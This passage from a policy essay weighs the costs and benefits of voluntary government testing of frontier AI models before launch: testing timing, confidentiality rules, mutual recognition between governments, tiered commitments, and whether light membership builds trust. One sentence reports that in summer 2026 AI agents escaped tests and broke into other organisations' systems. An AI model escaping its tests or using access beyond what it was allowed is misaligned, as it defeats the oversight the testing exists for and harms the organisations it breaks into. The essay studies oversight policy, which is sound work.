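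Careful companies that are behind and states without institutes therefore gain the most, while the leading companies and the governments that host them give up the most. The two groups rarely overlap because those able to build a frontier model have less use for testing help and lose more by holding back. Two benefits are partial exceptions: knowledge that only a government has, and proof that rivals are keeping their promises, which is worth most to those with the most to lose.

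### Design choices that change the balance

Companies could plan around a fixed testing period, but its starting date matters more than its length. In the invented example, 20 business days of testing would cost the company $32 million if the launch had to wait for all of it, and joining would bring a net loss of $26 million. If the same testing started early enough to delay the launch by only two days, joining could leave the company ahead. Starting early is practical at least some of the time. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside testers secure access to early versions of GPT-5, and METR received its first version four weeks before the launch.

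The drawback is that the developer may change the model in the meantime. Testers could examine an early version thoroughly and then spend two or three days checking the final one, with its safeguards in place. GPT-5.5 shows why the final check matters. The rules should also start the testing period only when the developer has handed over everything it promised, so that it cannot use up the testers' time by sending the model late.

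An institute that misses its deadline should lose the right to delay the launch. That would reassure companies, but it would make testing meaningless if the institute had too few staff to meet its deadlines. This is a real danger in the United States. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch* that CAISI's budget is too small for it to assess models systematically.

Confidentiality rules reduce the risk of leaks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that evaluators use company computers, have access only to what they need and wait before working for a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before joining a bank they have supervised. Working on site can be safer than working remotely, since the company does not have to send passwords or sensitive files over the internet.

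If such rules halved the chance of a leak in the example, the company would save $1.5 million. It would still lose $500,000 by joining if testing took a week, so confidentiality alone would not persuade it. Rules about what employees may tell evaluators would also be valuable. If OpenAI and METR had published clear ones in advance, the dispute over the dismissals would now be easier to judge.

Some protections go too far. Charnock, Williams and colleagues mention exit clauses that let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. A company would use such a clause when the findings were bad, so the published reports would all look reassuring. They also propose a better arrangement, in which the company may remove sensitive details but the evaluator controls the rest of the report and says whether the missing parts affect its conclusions.

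Mutual recognition, in which several governments accept the results of one test, would spare companies from repeating it. If three governments each tested the model for a week, one after another, the company's costs would triple to $36 million. The benefit would grow by much less, because the testers would often find the same faults.

Governments would first have to trust one another's methods, and the Network's first joint test showed that they cannot take this trust for granted. They would also need to stop companies from choosing the most lenient institute, perhaps by repeating a few randomly chosen tests. The US government wants to review American models before Britain does, so recognition is unlikely to cover tests that involve national security, but it could still remove a lot of duplication in other tests.

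A regime could also offer greater benefits to members that promise more. Under the test-ban treaty, countries get the monitoring data before they ratify, but a safety regime could give basic tests to every member and reserve long red-teaming projects for those that promise to fix serious faults before release.

But such a promise can be expensive. Suppose the company that gains $3.7 million from basic testing expects the promise to cost it $6 million. If it can keep the basic tests without making the promise, it will need additional services worth more than $6 million to agree. If refusing would also cost it the basic tests, additional services worth just over $2.3 million would be enough. Making the basic tests conditional on the promise is therefore a cheaper way to secure it, but a company that refuses will release its model without any outside test, and that risk is not worth taking when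 the model looks dangerous.

A law that requires outside assessment removes part of the cost of joining. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, so a company could use some of the same staff and documents for a voluntary regime. It would then weigh the benefits of membership against only the costs beyond those of the required audit.

### Does cheap membership build habits and trust?

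A common objection is that these incentives appeal least to the developers who most need restraint. A company determined to launch first will see free testing mainly as a delay. Careful companies will accept, so the regime will end up testing the models that need it least. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that responsible companies may also become reluctant to join, because they do not want to compete with outsiders who ignore the risks.

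Supporters can reply that membership that requires little at first can lead to closer cooperation, because people who work together learn each other's methods, sort out the contracts and become willing to share more. Anthropic's experience is the best evidence. The company began with METR's three-week visit in March 2026, and by the end of November it had embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's work with UK AISI also deepened over several months.

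But more than trust changed in 2026. That summer, agents from several developers escaped tests and broke into other organisations' systems, which gave the companies an urgent reason to accept outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had also been among the companies most willing to accept testing from the start. By September the heads of both had committed to hosting embedded evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had only expressed general support, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues.

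The Network is less encouraging, because its members have worked together for two years without accepting any binding obligations. Familiarity seems to help willing partners cooperate more, but not to make reluctant ones accept limits.

The objection is therefore mostly right about reckless developers, but membership that demands little still has some value. Careful companies have accidents too, and the tests have found faults in their models that their own staff had missed. If a government later required testing, shared procedures and trained evaluators would also help it enforce the law sooner. The main danger is that customers and politicians will treat membership as proof of safety and see less need for such a law. A regime can reduce that danger by publishing what each member has promised and which tests its models have undergone, so that a company cannot appear to have agreed to more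 than it has.
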